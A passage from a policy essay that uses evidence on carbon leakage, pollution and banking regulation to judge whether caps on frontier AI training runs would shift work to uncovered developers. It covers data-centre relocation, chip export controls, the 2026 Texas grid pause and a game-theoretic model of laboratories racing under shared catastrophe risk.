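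The mechanism works only if the resources are scarce enough that when one firm gets more, another gets less, and if its effect outweighs those of the other channels. Chen and colleagues cite Winchester and Rausch, who argue that the result depends on how strongly fossil fuel supply responds to price. If producers keep extracting almost as much fuel when its price falls, someone outside the rule will burn what the covered firms no longer buy.

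### What simulations predict

In *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, Branger and Quirion (2013) collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 simulation studies published between 2004 and 2012. In simulations without charges on imports, the leakage rate was typically between 5 and 25 per cent, with a mean of 14 per cent. The lowest estimate was 2 per cent and the highest 41 per cent.

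The agreement may be partly artificial. Branger and Quirion point out that modellers compare their results with earlier ones and can change their settings if a figure looks odd. Most of the studies also used the same database of world trade, so they aren't 25 independent measurements.

Chen and colleagues found a wider range of leakage rates, from −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent. Their sample includes more studies of single sectors, especially energy. In an economy-wide model, the average includes activities that cannot easily move, such as heating homes, and much of the reduction comes from these. A model of the electricity or steel industry leaves them out. This may explain why economy-wide models in Chen and colleagues' sample gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than the others, after adjusting for other differences. However, Branger and Quirion found the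 opposite in their own sample, so the type of model does not reliably predict whether the leakage rate will be higher or lower.

Both reviews found lower leakage where the rule covered more of the world's emissions. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, covering another 10 per cent of global emissions reduced the leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. Leakage also depends on which countries join. In a simulation they cite by Paroussos and colleagues, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 per cent to 3 per cent when China joined the European Union's effort. China is a large market with many energy-intensive factories, so its participation removed the most likely place for production to move.

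#### How leakage can exceed 100 per cent

Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, simulated the Kyoto Protocol and produced a much higher estimate. Under some assumptions leakage reached 130 per cent, so the treaty raised world emissions in the simulation. The IPCC gives the range of his results as 25 to 130 per cent and attributes the high figures to three assumptions.

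He assumed that energy-intensive products are identical wherever they come from, so customers switch supplier for a small difference in price. Most trade models instead treat foreign and domestic steel as imperfect substitutes. He also assumed increasing returns to scale, meaning that producing more lowers the cost of each unit. When production moves abroad, unit costs fall at foreign plants and rise at domestic ones, which moves still more production abroad. In his model, a few large firms dominate each industry and plan their output with their rivals in mind, so a foreign firm can exploit a competitor's higher costs.

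Production abroad may also be dirtier. If foreign steelworks replaced every tonne of lost domestic output and emitted 30 per cent more carbon per tonne, the leakage rate would be 130 per cent.

Economists measure carbon leakage in tonnes of carbon dioxide, which do the same damage wherever they are emitted. The leakage rate therefore already accounts for dirtier production abroad, and at 100 per cent the rise in foreign emissions cancels the cut at home. A leakage rate for AI counts compute, so researchers would have to multiply it by the danger ratio (the danger per unit of compute at uncovered developers relative to covered ones) before comparing it with a carbon leakage rate.

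The IPCC thought Babiker's extreme results unlikely in practice. To produce them, a country would have to obtain most of its reductions by driving away energy-intensive industries that trade internationally, which produce only 15 to 20 per cent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions. Governments have usually protected these industries with exemptions instead. Transport costs, local market conditions and differences between products also favour local suppliers.

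Branger and Quirion note that a rate above 100 per cent lies well outside the range in their sample. But their average does not rule out a high rate in a particular industry. The IPCC cites an estimate of 29 per cent for European cement at a permit price of about $50 a tonne. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation*, a paper from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, puts the rate for European steel at 25 to 30 per cent or much higher, unless covered firms become substantially more efficient.

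### What researchers observed

Studies of what happened after a rule took effect found more mixed results. The table shows the averages that Chen and colleagues calculated for different kinds of leakage under emissions trading.

| Outcome outside the rule | Evidence | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 13 estimates, 3 studies | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
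| Electricity generation, all fuels | 60 estimates, 4 studies | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Electricity generation from coal | Part of the same studies | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| Electricity generation from other fuels | Part of the same studies | 0.39 | −0.05 to 0.83 |
| Emissions at uncovered parts of the same company | 4 studies | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 25 estimates, 4 studies | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

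The intervals show clear evidence of leakage for investment, but for trade in goods they are compatible with no effect. The figures are not leakage rates and each row measures something different, so the 1.07 for investment does not mean that investment leaks thirty-five times as much as trade.

#### Why trade hardly changed

Most of the trade studies concern the European Union's carbon market. For one of these, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) examined both the value of trade flows and their carbon content. According to Chen and colleagues, only one of the trade studies, by Wang and Kuusi, found leakage, and the amount was small.

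This could mean that the risk was exaggerated, or that the market put little pressure on the exposed firms. In the years that most of these studies cover, the European Union gave vulnerable industries many free permits. Permits were also a small part of many firms' costs, and some firms could pass the cost on to customers. Studies from this period therefore cannot show how the same firms would respond to a strict rule.

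#### Investment and footloose industries

Firms moved investment even where emissions permits were cheap. China tested emissions trading in several regions before introducing a national market. Permits in these pilots averaged about $5 a tonne, yet researchers found that within three years covered firms were setting up more subsidiaries elsewhere in China and abroad. Some of these firms may have gone abroad for other reasons, because the Belt and Road Initiative, the Chinese government's programme of foreign infrastructure and investment, was lowering the costs and risks of foreign projects at the same time.

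The number of subsidiaries is also a poor measure of emissions. A company that opens a sales office abroad adds a subsidiary without moving any production, while one new steelworks could add millions of tonnes of emissions. The evidence that investment responds to carbon rules is therefore fairly good, but it does not show how much of the environmental benefit was lost.

Studies of European firms found more investment leakage in footloose industries, which can move easily because they have less money tied up in buildings and machines. Heavy plants are harder to move because their owners cannot recover what they have spent on them, and because products such as cement are expensive to transport over long distances. This may help explain why the most polluting industries do not always respond most to pollution rules. They face the highest regulatory costs, but moving may cost them even more.

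The evidence conflicts on whether regulation shifts emissions within companies. In the Chinese pilots, covered firms shifted emissions to uncovered sister companies. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no significant evidence of such shifts among multinational companies in the European market. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies reduced emissions both at facilities covered by the local rules and at facilities that were not. Chen and colleagues suggest that energy-saving practices spread within the companies, which would be a case of negative leakage.

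#### Lead batteries in Mexico

One of the clearest cases of relocation came after the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009. Most of the affected plants recycled used car batteries and other lead-acid batteries. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) traced the effects on both sides of the US-Mexico border.

Airborne lead fell sharply near the affected American plants. American exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recycling plants increased production relative to comparable industries. Tanaka and colleagues compared babies born within two miles of those Mexican plants with babies born slightly farther away. Low birth weight became more common in the nearer group, according to the NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico*.

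The study is persuasive because its separate findings support each other. A general decline in the health of Mexican infants would have affected both groups of babies, and a general boom in Mexican industry would have raised production in the comparison industries too. Old batteries are easy to transport, Mexico borders the United States, and Mexican plants were already doing the same work under weaker standards, which helps explain the result.

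Lead differs from carbon dioxide because it harms mainly the people who live nearby. The harm therefore depends on how many people live near each plant, how well the plant controls its dust and how healthy the neighbours already are. To know whether the American rule did more harm than good overall, one would have to compare the damage to health in Mexico with the benefit to families near the American plants, who breathed cleaner air. An American regulator who looked only at American air would have counted the rule as a complete success.

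### Partial coverage inside one market

Leakage is often strongest when covered and uncovered producers serve the same customers, because uncovered producers can increase their output without building factories abroad or finding new buyers.

*Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives a hypothetical example. The Netherlands puts its own carbon price on Dutch power stations, which reduces their demand for emissions by one tonne. The country then imports more electricity from its neighbours, whose power stations emit one tonne more. The leakage rate is 100 per cent, even though customers notice no difference in their electricity.

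#### Exempt power stations in California

Fowlie (2007), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated an emissions limit that applied to power stations in California but exempted those in other states that sold electricity there. The limit reduced the industry's emissions by 9 to 10 per cent when it covered every producer, but by only about 3 per cent when out-of-state producers were exempt, and each tonne of reduction then cost nearly three times as much. Higher emissions from exempt producers cancelled out 62 to 65 per cent of the reductions at covered ones.

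These figures imply that covered power stations cut the industry's emissions by about 8 per cent, and exempt ones added back about 5 per cent. Most of the lost benefit therefore came from leakage, and only a small part from fewer power stations having to make reductions.

Fowlie also set out a simplified theory with a fixed number of firms selling an identical product, each choosing its output in view of what the others produce. Suppose there are n uncovered firms, all emitting e₀ per unit of output, and that every covered firm emits e₁. Her equations then imply:

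leakage rate in output = n ÷ (n + 1)

leakage rate in emissions = n ÷ (n + 1) × (e₀ ÷ e₁)

With one uncovered firm, half the output that covered firms lose reappears outside the rule, and with four the share is 80 per cent. If those four firms also emit 50 per cent more per unit of output than covered firms, leakage in emissions is 120 per cent, and total emissions rise. The permit price doesn't appear in either formula, because a higher price increases the reduction and the leakage in the same proportion. Chen and colleagues similarly found that carbon prices explained very little of the variation in leakage rates between simulations.

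The formula assumes that uncovered firms can expand at a constant cost. A power company whose plants already run at full capacity cannot do this until it builds another plant. The theory also covers only the short run, so it leaves out new plants and cleaner equipment. Fowlie's simulation of California is more realistic because it included limits on the capacity of individual plants.

She finds that a partial rule can be better than a complete one. In an industry with only a few firms, companies can keep prices high by producing too little, and some of the output may come from inefficient plants. If the exempt firms are more efficient, a partial rule shifts production towards them, and the gain from cheaper production can outweigh the harm from the extra pollution. The same shift makes matters worse if the covered firms are more efficient.

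#### Cleaner power across the state line

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative is a partial rule of this kind. It limits emissions from power stations in a group of north-eastern US states, while neighbouring states on connected grids do not take part. Fell and Maniloff (2018) studied the result, and Chen and colleagues discuss this study alongside others of the same market.

Covered states generated less electricity from coal and imported more, mainly from efficient gas-fired plants nearby. Output therefore leaked to relatively clean producers outside the rule. If a gas plant emits half as much as the coal plant it replaces, moving all of the coal plant's output across the border produces an emissions leakage rate of 50 per cent, and total emissions still fall. In the terms used for AI, the danger ratio is one half.

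Cheaper gas would have encouraged a shift away from coal even without a rule. Zhou and Huang, whose work the review cites, attributed more of the rise in gas generation to falling gas prices than to the regional limit. Some of the coal that power stations stopped burning may also have gone abroad. Daubanes and colleagues estimated leakage in American electricity at 42 per cent but warned that the rate could exceed 100 per cent if coal exports and higher gas production were counted. Whether a rule appears to work can therefore depend on which effects a study includes.

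Leakage also depends on market structure. In the United States, electricity companies trade across state lines for profit. In China, state-regulated monopolies control transmission and distribution, so Chen and colleagues consider leakage through electricity trade less likely there.

#### Exempt small firms

A size threshold can create leakage within a country. Chen and colleagues describe two modelling studies in which thresholds for joining an emissions trading system moved resources towards exempt firms that polluted more. In one of them, Kurz (2024) argues that the usual criteria favour small and inefficient producers. Exempting a small firm spares it paperwork but also gives it a cost advantage over cleaner competitors. The risk is lower in industries such as cement and chemicals, where a few large companies control much of the market.

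#### Foreign bank branches in Britain

British bank capital requirements also covered only some lenders. A capital requirement obliges a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, which can absorb losses. British regulators set these requirements for British-owned banks and the subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not for the British branches of foreign banks, which remain under their home country's supervisors. The British rule therefore applied to a German bank's London office if it was legally a subsidiary, but not if it was a branch.

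Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro‐Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that covered banks lent less when British regulators raised their capital requirements. Foreign branches, which were not covered, lent more when competing covered banks faced tighter requirements, offsetting about a third of the initial reduction in lending.

Branches expanded their lending more when their own competitors faced stricter requirements, which makes it more likely that the requirements caused the change. If a growing economy had raised all lending, branches would have expanded whether or not their competitors faced stricter rules.

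The one-third leakage rate is for loans, not for the risk of a banking crisis. By the break-even condition, the rule still reduced total risk unless the branches' extra loans were more than three times as risky as the ones they replaced. The amount of lending doesn't show whether they were, because the branches' home supervisors may have been strict or lax.

### What carries over to AI

These studies make it likely that a cap on some developers would cause some leakage, but they don't show how much. The averages of 14 and 27 per cent are especially poor estimates, because many of the simulations behind them cover whole economies, including activities that hardly compete across borders. Developers who sell similar models to the same customers are more like Californian power stations or London banks. Leakage in those two markets ranged from about a third to nearly two-thirds, though the California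 figure comes from a simulation. However, uncovered firms in both markets could expand quickly, which an AI developer could do only if it had spare chips.

Two of Babiker's assumptions fit AI fairly well. A few companies dominate the largest training runs, and models are expensive to train but cost much less to serve to additional customers. His third assumption, identical products, fits less well, since models differ in ability, price and reliability. But an industry with few firms can still have low leakage. In Fowlie's theory, leakage is lowest when few uncovered competitors can take over the work. For AI, the number of capable developers outside a cap therefore matters more than how concentrated the industry is.

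Most of the evidence concerns rules that make an activity more expensive. A firm can pay a carbon price and carry on, but a developer cannot buy permission to exceed a cap on training runs. How firms respond to a $5 permit is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to a prohibition. The Chinese pilots suggest that new investment can move before existing facilities do, so researchers looking for leakage after an AI rule should follow plans for new data centres as well as current training runs.

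Leakage would also appear more slowly in AI than in electricity. Customers need replacement electricity as soon as a power station shuts down, but if a developer gives up a large training run, its customers can keep using the models it already has. They have a reason to leave only when a competitor offers something better, perhaps a year later, so a study that stopped after six months could miss most of the leakage.

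AI may have a closer parallel to the abatement resource effect than to the cement market. Experienced researchers are scarce, so if covered developers responded to a cap by hiring more of them for safety work, uncovered developers might have to do less training research. If covered developers dismissed researchers instead, uncovered developers could hire them, and the effect would reverse.

Measuring harm is a more serious difficulty, because catastrophes caused by AI would be rare and researchers cannot wait for enough of them to compare one rule with another. Carbon researchers, by contrast, can add up tonnes emitted, and Tanaka and colleagues could compare birth outcomes. Even a leakage rate of 10 per cent would be little reassurance if the added work by uncovered developers included a training run that caused a disaster.

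Knowledge also differs from cement in that any number of developers can use the same published training method or model weights, whereas a tonne of cement can be used only once. When covered developers do less research, uncovered ones may have less to copy, which could make leakage negative. Chen and colleagues' review contains no observational evidence on the spread of technology under carbon markets, so it can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

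## Whether training runs can move

A cap on training can push work elsewhere only if someone there can do it. A covered developer might train its next model in a country where the cap doesn't apply, or a developer already based there might train more than planned. Other developers might keep their runs just below the compute threshold, which avoids the rule without moving any work.

An American laboratory that moves a training run abroad already has researchers, money and a tested method, so it mainly needs a building there with enough chips and electricity. A foreign rival trying to expand may have the building and the staff but too few advanced chips.

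Moving a training run avoids a rule only if the rule depends on where training takes place. A company that trained in Canada and sold its model in New York and Paris would still have to comply with the New York and European laws. A cap that applied only to data centres inside a country's borders would be much easier to escape.

### What a large run needs

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, takes 100,000 advanced chips about a month. Chips are easy to ship, so a company allowed to buy them can install them in almost any country with a suitable building. The main exception is China, because the United States restricts what chipmakers may sell there.

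The United States loosened that restriction in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the company's best. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The estimate is of permitted purchases, not deliveries, and the Chinese government has reportedly limited purchases to protect its own chipmakers. But a tenth of the permitted chips would be enough for a training run at the American threshold.

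A site with enough electricity is harder to get. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, then 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts. Many planned data centres are larger than that. In Texas, developers have asked to connect more than 1,800 projects to the main grid, as Casper reported in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026). The requests total 474 gigawatts, an average of about 260 megawatts each, and data centres account for roughly 90 per cent of that. The state's record demand, set on 22 July 2026, was 91 gigawatts. The grid therefore can't connect all these projects soon, and developers will probably never build some of them.

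A developer can respond to a cap quickly by renting an existing data centre abroad, if the owner has enough free chips, but a new data centre requires waiting for construction and a grid connection. In the short run, relocation therefore depends on spare capacity abroad, as leakage did in California's electricity market. A company with data centres in several countries could also make room for training at a foreign site by serving that site's customers from its American ones, if the foreign site were large enough.

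Contracts make it costly to abandon a site. In Ohio, large data centres must pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 per cent of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). A lasting cap would therefore probably affect where companies build before it made them leave existing sites, as with cement works.

Specialist staff need not move when a run does, since a researcher in London can design and supervise a run in another country. The UK government's impact assessment *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says officials know of no frontier model training in British data centres. Yet people in Britain help to develop frontier models, and this work contributed about £2 billion to the economy in 2024. Staffing is more of an obstacle for a foreign rival that wants to expand, since it has to recruit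 people who already know how to manage very large runs.

Money crosses borders more easily than power stations, but private AI investment is concentrated in a few places. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites $109 billion in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China. These figures exclude state funding and are now two years old. An American laboratory could pay for a training run abroad with its own money, whereas a foreign rival would have to raise more.

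A covered developer could therefore move a run within months if it found enough chips to rent, but would need much longer if it had to build a data center. A foreign developer could expand quickly only if it already had spare chips or could get more.

### What a developer would save by leaving

Even a developer that can move needs a reason to. There are few figures for what AI laws cost developers. When the British government asked companies what transparency duties on training data would cost, OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) referred to an earlier answer that contains no figure. Abiri gives an estimate from banking that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. But that law changed the rules for the whole banking industry, so the figure is a poor guide to what the much narrower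 state AI laws cost.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer rents 100,000 chips for 700 hours at $2 per chip per hour, so the computing for one run costs $140 million. It also spends $10 million a year on compliance, including $6 million on fifteen specialists and $4 million on outside tests and an audit. A year of compliance costs about 7 per cent as much as the computing for one run, and at most 2 per cent of the revenue of any company that the state laws treat as large. If computing abroad cost 10 per cent more, moving the run would add $14 million, which is more than the developer would save even if the move freed it from the law entirely.

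A cap gives a developer a stronger financial incentive to leave than compliance costs do, because it prevents the run altogether. If the developer expects the finished model to earn $400 million more than it costs, the developer could pay twice as much for computing abroad and still come out $260 million ahead. Even if compliance cost ten times the estimate, the cap's incentive to leave would still be four times as large.

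A temporary pause falls in between. If waiting six months would cost the developer a quarter of its expected profit, it would pay up to $100 million to avoid the wait. But it would need a foreign site ready well within those six months. A short pause would therefore cause little relocation unless developers could immediately rent enough chips abroad, while a pause with no end date would give them a reason to build there.

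Duties that look mild can have the same effect if they cause long delays. A company that must wait six months for a regulator to approve its model loses the same $100 million, even if the paperwork costs little. The American state laws avoid this problem because they require no such approval.

Besides costing developers money, disclosure can reveal sensitive information. OpenAI warned that developers would probably give the British market a lower priority if Britain required them to reveal more of this information than other countries did. It was particularly concerned about lists of individual works or web addresses used in training, which could expose trade secrets. The American state laws do not require such lists.

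### The claim that rules drive training abroad

OpenAI told the British government that companies decide where to train based on how clear the regulations are, how much infrastructure costs and how easy it is to comply. It argued that complex and expensive requirements give developers an incentive to train elsewhere, and that researchers gather where training takes place. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted a broad exception that would let developers copy copyrighted works for training.

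British copyright law is a useful test of whether training runs move because it depends on where the copying happens. A developer usually needs permission to copy protected works in Britain during training, but it can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain. A large model may learn from billions of works, and getting permission for all of them would be so difficult that the law works more like a ban than a duty to disclose.

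The largest runs have taken place outside Britain. Onward, a British think tank, blames copyright law and points out that even Stability AI, a London company, says it trains entirely outside the country. In its impact assessment, the UK government calls copyright law a significant constraint on training competitive general-purpose models in Britain.

But Britain also lacks other things that large runs need. Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies' economic modelling defective* (2026) publicises a critique that blames shortages of skills, computing capacity, infrastructure, energy and land. The agency represents copyright holders, so it too has an interest in the answer. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects permissive copyright law to attract training but says other factors matter too, and it describes the evidence on copyright's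 effect as "limited and uncertain".

Copyright law is also an incomplete explanation. Japan has had a broad exception for this kind of copying since 2019, and Singapore has one too, but neither has attracted frontier training on the American scale. Economists found something similar with pollution, where a strict rule can discourage an industry without determining where it settles. The industry also never arrived in Britain, so the British case doesn't show how readily companies would leave sites they already use.

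#### Does oversight slow developers down?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects the broader claim that safety oversight slows developers enough to matter. He argues that clear rules can save time because companies know in advance what a regulator will require. His examples include a British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. At the US Food and Drug Administration, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process. He also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

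These examples show that a well-run regulator causes less delay than a slow one, but not that regulated companies move faster than unregulated ones would. Firms also had to qualify for the British scheme, so its participants may have been unusually well prepared. Abiri presents an investor survey as early evidence on AI regulation, but the questions were about digital assets. His most relevant AI example is IBM's report that adopting standards for the origin of data cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58 per cent. IBM was describing its own programme, and data clearance is a small part of developing a frontier model.

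Abiri also disputes the idea that American companies' Chinese rivals are unregulated. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass security assessments before offering generative AI services to the public. He cites a report that this requirement delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. Later approvals were faster. Eleven companies had reportedly received approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

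The Baidu delay supports his point about China but weakens his case that oversight slows development only a little, because six months is a long time in a race measured in months. The Chinese rules also apply to services offered to the public and do not limit the size of training runs, so they would not stop a Chinese developer from expanding in response to an American cap. They could make its work less dangerous, although much of the assessment they require concerns political content.

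Abiri accepts that badly designed regulation can do harm, and his argument is about safety oversight, not bans on large runs. It is convincing for the disclosure laws now in force, because they take little of a developer's time or money. It is much less reassuring about a cap on the size of runs, because a developer could not do a run above the cap however efficiently it handled the paperwork.

### What American chip controls show

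American export controls offer a partial test of whether developers can replace a missing input. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls restrict Chinese developers but not American ones, whereas a domestic cap would do the reverse. Evidence from the controls is therefore most useful for judging how easily developers outside an American cap could expand.

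Chinese companies found several substitutes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, describes how they made advanced chips with older equipment and more manufacturing steps. It cites a press report that the share of usable chips on one Huawei production line had risen from 20 to 40 per cent, so more than half were still discarded. Huawei also had time to stockpile imported memory, because the press reported on planned restrictions six months before they took effect. A government that announced a training cap well in advance would similarly give developers time to prepare a foreign site.

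DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reduced the computing power its models needed. Abiri cites a training cost of about $6 million for a model comparable to one from OpenAI, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, but adds that total development probably cost DeepSeek much more. According to Rhodium Group, DeepSeek said limited access to chips was a significant obstacle. Better methods therefore made up for some of the shortage, but the company still had reason to want more chips.

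Other companies rented chips that they could not buy. Tang and Tran describe remote access to foreign data centres as the easiest option for companies under the controls, and report that some users linked to China hid their identities by using intermediaries. These rentals are the clearest evidence that computing can move abroad while the developer stays at home. But renting can be more expensive and less predictable than owning chips, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time.

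Tang and Tran also indicate how the controls affected Chinese buyers. Before the change in January 2026, the best Nvidia chip they could legally buy was the H20, which by one estimate was one-sixth as powerful as the H200, so a developer would have needed 600,000 H20s to match 100,000 H200s, along with more electricity and more equipment to connect them. The H200 licences came with a 25 per cent tariff and checks on who uses the chips.

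Under a condition of these licences, total shipments to China may not exceed half the equivalent shipments to users in the United States. If an American cap led developers to buy fewer H200s, the Chinese allowance would shrink too. The effect would probably be small, because American data centres are already replacing the H200 with newer chips. But the condition shows that a cap would not necessarily free up large numbers of chips for foreign rivals to buy.

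The export controls cannot be used to estimate the leakage rate of a training cap. Chinese developers adapted because they lacked chips, not because American companies had stopped training, and they would have wanted more chips in either case. Their experience is also a poor guide to whether an American laboratory would move abroad, because that laboratory would have money and established suppliers and could look for a site in a country where Nvidia sells its best chips.

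### The Texas pause

The Texas pause tests more directly whether data centres can move. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the main grid until they had audited the projects. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), the audit covers each project's finances, ownership, electricity and water use, and effects on nearby communities. The grid operator also postponed its study of how much power it could allocate to the first group of projects.

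Developers could continue without leaving Texas. About 50 of the state's counties lie outside the grid operator's region, and projects that generate all their own electricity do not need its approval. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* identifies private gas generators as one remaining workaround. A company that used them would avoid the pause without moving its computing, although it might pollute more.

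Leaving Texas could be expensive. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a large project that withdrew would have to pay the utility's costs to date and would get back only 20 per cent of its remaining security deposit, though regulators were under pressure to allow larger refunds. New York was not an obvious alternative because it had already begun its own year-long halt in July.

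The early reports, from August, describe delays and possible workarounds but no completed moves. Cobler (2026) wrote in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy experts doubted the audits would do much to curb growth. A few weeks would be too short to show whether developers will move, because they need time to find land, power and a builder elsewhere.

Counting withdrawals will not show whether projects have moved either. A company may apply in several states while planning to build in only one, so it could drop its Texas application without moving anything, or build at a site elsewhere that it already preferred. Researchers would need to match abandoned Texas projects with new ones under the same owners, then compare them with those owners' plans from before August. The ownership details in the audit could help, if companies supply them. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800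 data center projects* that only 28 of 377 data-centre firms replied to an earlier survey by regulators about water and power.

The pause also applies to far more than AI training, including cryptocurrency mining and ordinary cloud storage, yet developers can still train models of any size in data centres that already have power. Even if many projects clearly left Texas, that would be weak evidence about a national cap. A company that moved its project to Oklahoma would keep the same currency, federal law and easy access to suppliers, while a company escaping a national cap would have to find chips and power in another country.

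## Whether rivals speed up when some developers slow down

A cap can increase training elsewhere even if no training run moves abroad, because customers, investors and researchers may leave a slowed developer for a rival the cap doesn't cover. That rival also gets a better chance of leading the industry.

The rival might use these advantages to speed up, or it might continue as planned. It might also slow down, since a slower competitor leaves it more time for precautions. Leakage would then be negative. The evidence comes from economic models, games played by volunteers, and the short pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026.

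### A race for a prize under a shared danger

Gan models three laboratories during a hypothetical period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses one share of its compute to use for capability research throughout the period, while its share for safety research is fixed. A laboratory that chooses a smaller share takes longer to reach the end of the period, but not proportionally longer, because its stock of compute keeps growing. Cutting the share from 50 to 25 per cent increases the time from 18 to about 22 months.

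Speed adds danger because the laboratories reach each level of capability with less safety knowledge. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period in a cumulative hazard, H, which gives the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three. Laboratory n therefore has this payoff:

payoff = e^(−(H₁ + H₂ + H₃) ÷ 3) × e^(−r × Tₙ) × (B + Π × pₙ)

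From left to right, the formula multiplies the probability of no catastrophe, a discount of 0.25 per cent (r) for each month until the laboratory arrives at time Tₙ, and the value of what the laboratory then owns. It owns B whether or not it leads the market, and it has a chance pₙ of also winning a prize Π for commercial leadership.

That chance depends on who arrives first. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. If all three laboratories arrived a month earlier, their odds against each other would stay the same.

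The laboratories go faster than they would jointly choose, for two reasons. A laboratory that speeds up endangers all three but counts only the danger to its own value. It also improves its odds by worsening those of its rivals, which gains the industry as a whole nothing. Gan combines these reasons in a test. With N laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by all of them would cut the cumulative hazard by at least:

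N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here κ, the advantage from a month's head start, is 0.075, and Gan sets π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, at one half. For three laboratories, the result is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. Under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint value, a cut of 0.0025 is enough.

The two tests lead to very different outcomes because they are so far apart. Racing laboratories put 50 per cent of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06 per cent, take 69 months and face a probability of about 6 per cent. A common rule that may delay arrival by no more than a year lowers the probability only to 47 per cent.

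### When one laboratory holds back

Gan then restrains one laboratory and lets the other two choose whatever research share suits them best.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one restrained | Catastrophe probability, all restrained | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
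| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals also slow down in every case, so leakage is negative. In the top row, the restrained laboratory cuts its research share by about 50 percentage points, and each rival cuts its share by 15. Because the laboratories have equal compute, the leakage rate is about minus 60 per cent.

Even so, a single laboratory's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule does. A calculation that Gan does not make, but that the paper's figures allow, shows why. A catastrophe probability of 75 per cent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and the common rule's 5.8 per cent to 0.060. If one laboratory slowed to the common rule's pace and its rivals changed nothing, the average hazard would be:

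(0.060 + 1.386 + 1.386) ÷ 3 = 0.944

The probability of catastrophe would then be 1 − e^(−0.944), or about 61 per cent. One laboratory's restraint lowers the probability by 14 percentage points, and the rivals' response lowers it by another 4. The remaining gap, from 57 to 6 per cent, is due to incomplete coverage, since two of the three laboratories are still racing. It would remain even if leakage were zero.

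The rivals' response also lowers their hazard by a smaller proportion than their compute. By the same method, each rival's hazard falls by only about a tenth when it cuts its research compute by 30 per cent. Measured in hazard instead of compute, the leakage rate is roughly minus 20 to minus 25 per cent.

### When rivals speed up instead

In Gan's model, when one of the three laboratories falls back, each of the other two has a better chance of winning, rising from one third towards one half. A head start is worth most in an even contest, so they have a reason to speed up. But they also have a reason to slow down, because a laboratory with better prospects has more to lose in a catastrophe.

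The size of the prize decides which reason is stronger. If one laboratory holds back slightly in an otherwise even race, its rivals slow down when:

Π ÷ B > N × (N − 2)

Rivals speed up when the prize is below a threshold that rises with the number of laboratories. With three laboratories the threshold is three times B, the value Gan assumes, so a slight restraint has no effect on rivals at first. The threshold is eight times B with four laboratories and fifteen times B with five. Slight restraint by one of many competitors is therefore more likely to cause positive leakage than the same restraint in a race between two, where the threshold is zero.

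Rivals are more likely to slow down when the restraint on other developers is larger. The payoff formula implies that if one of three laboratories effectively drops out, the other two speed up only if the prize is worth less than B. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth three times B.

All these numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, then set the value of a head start to match. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule still reduces it, to 3.8 per cent, but there is much less risk to remove.

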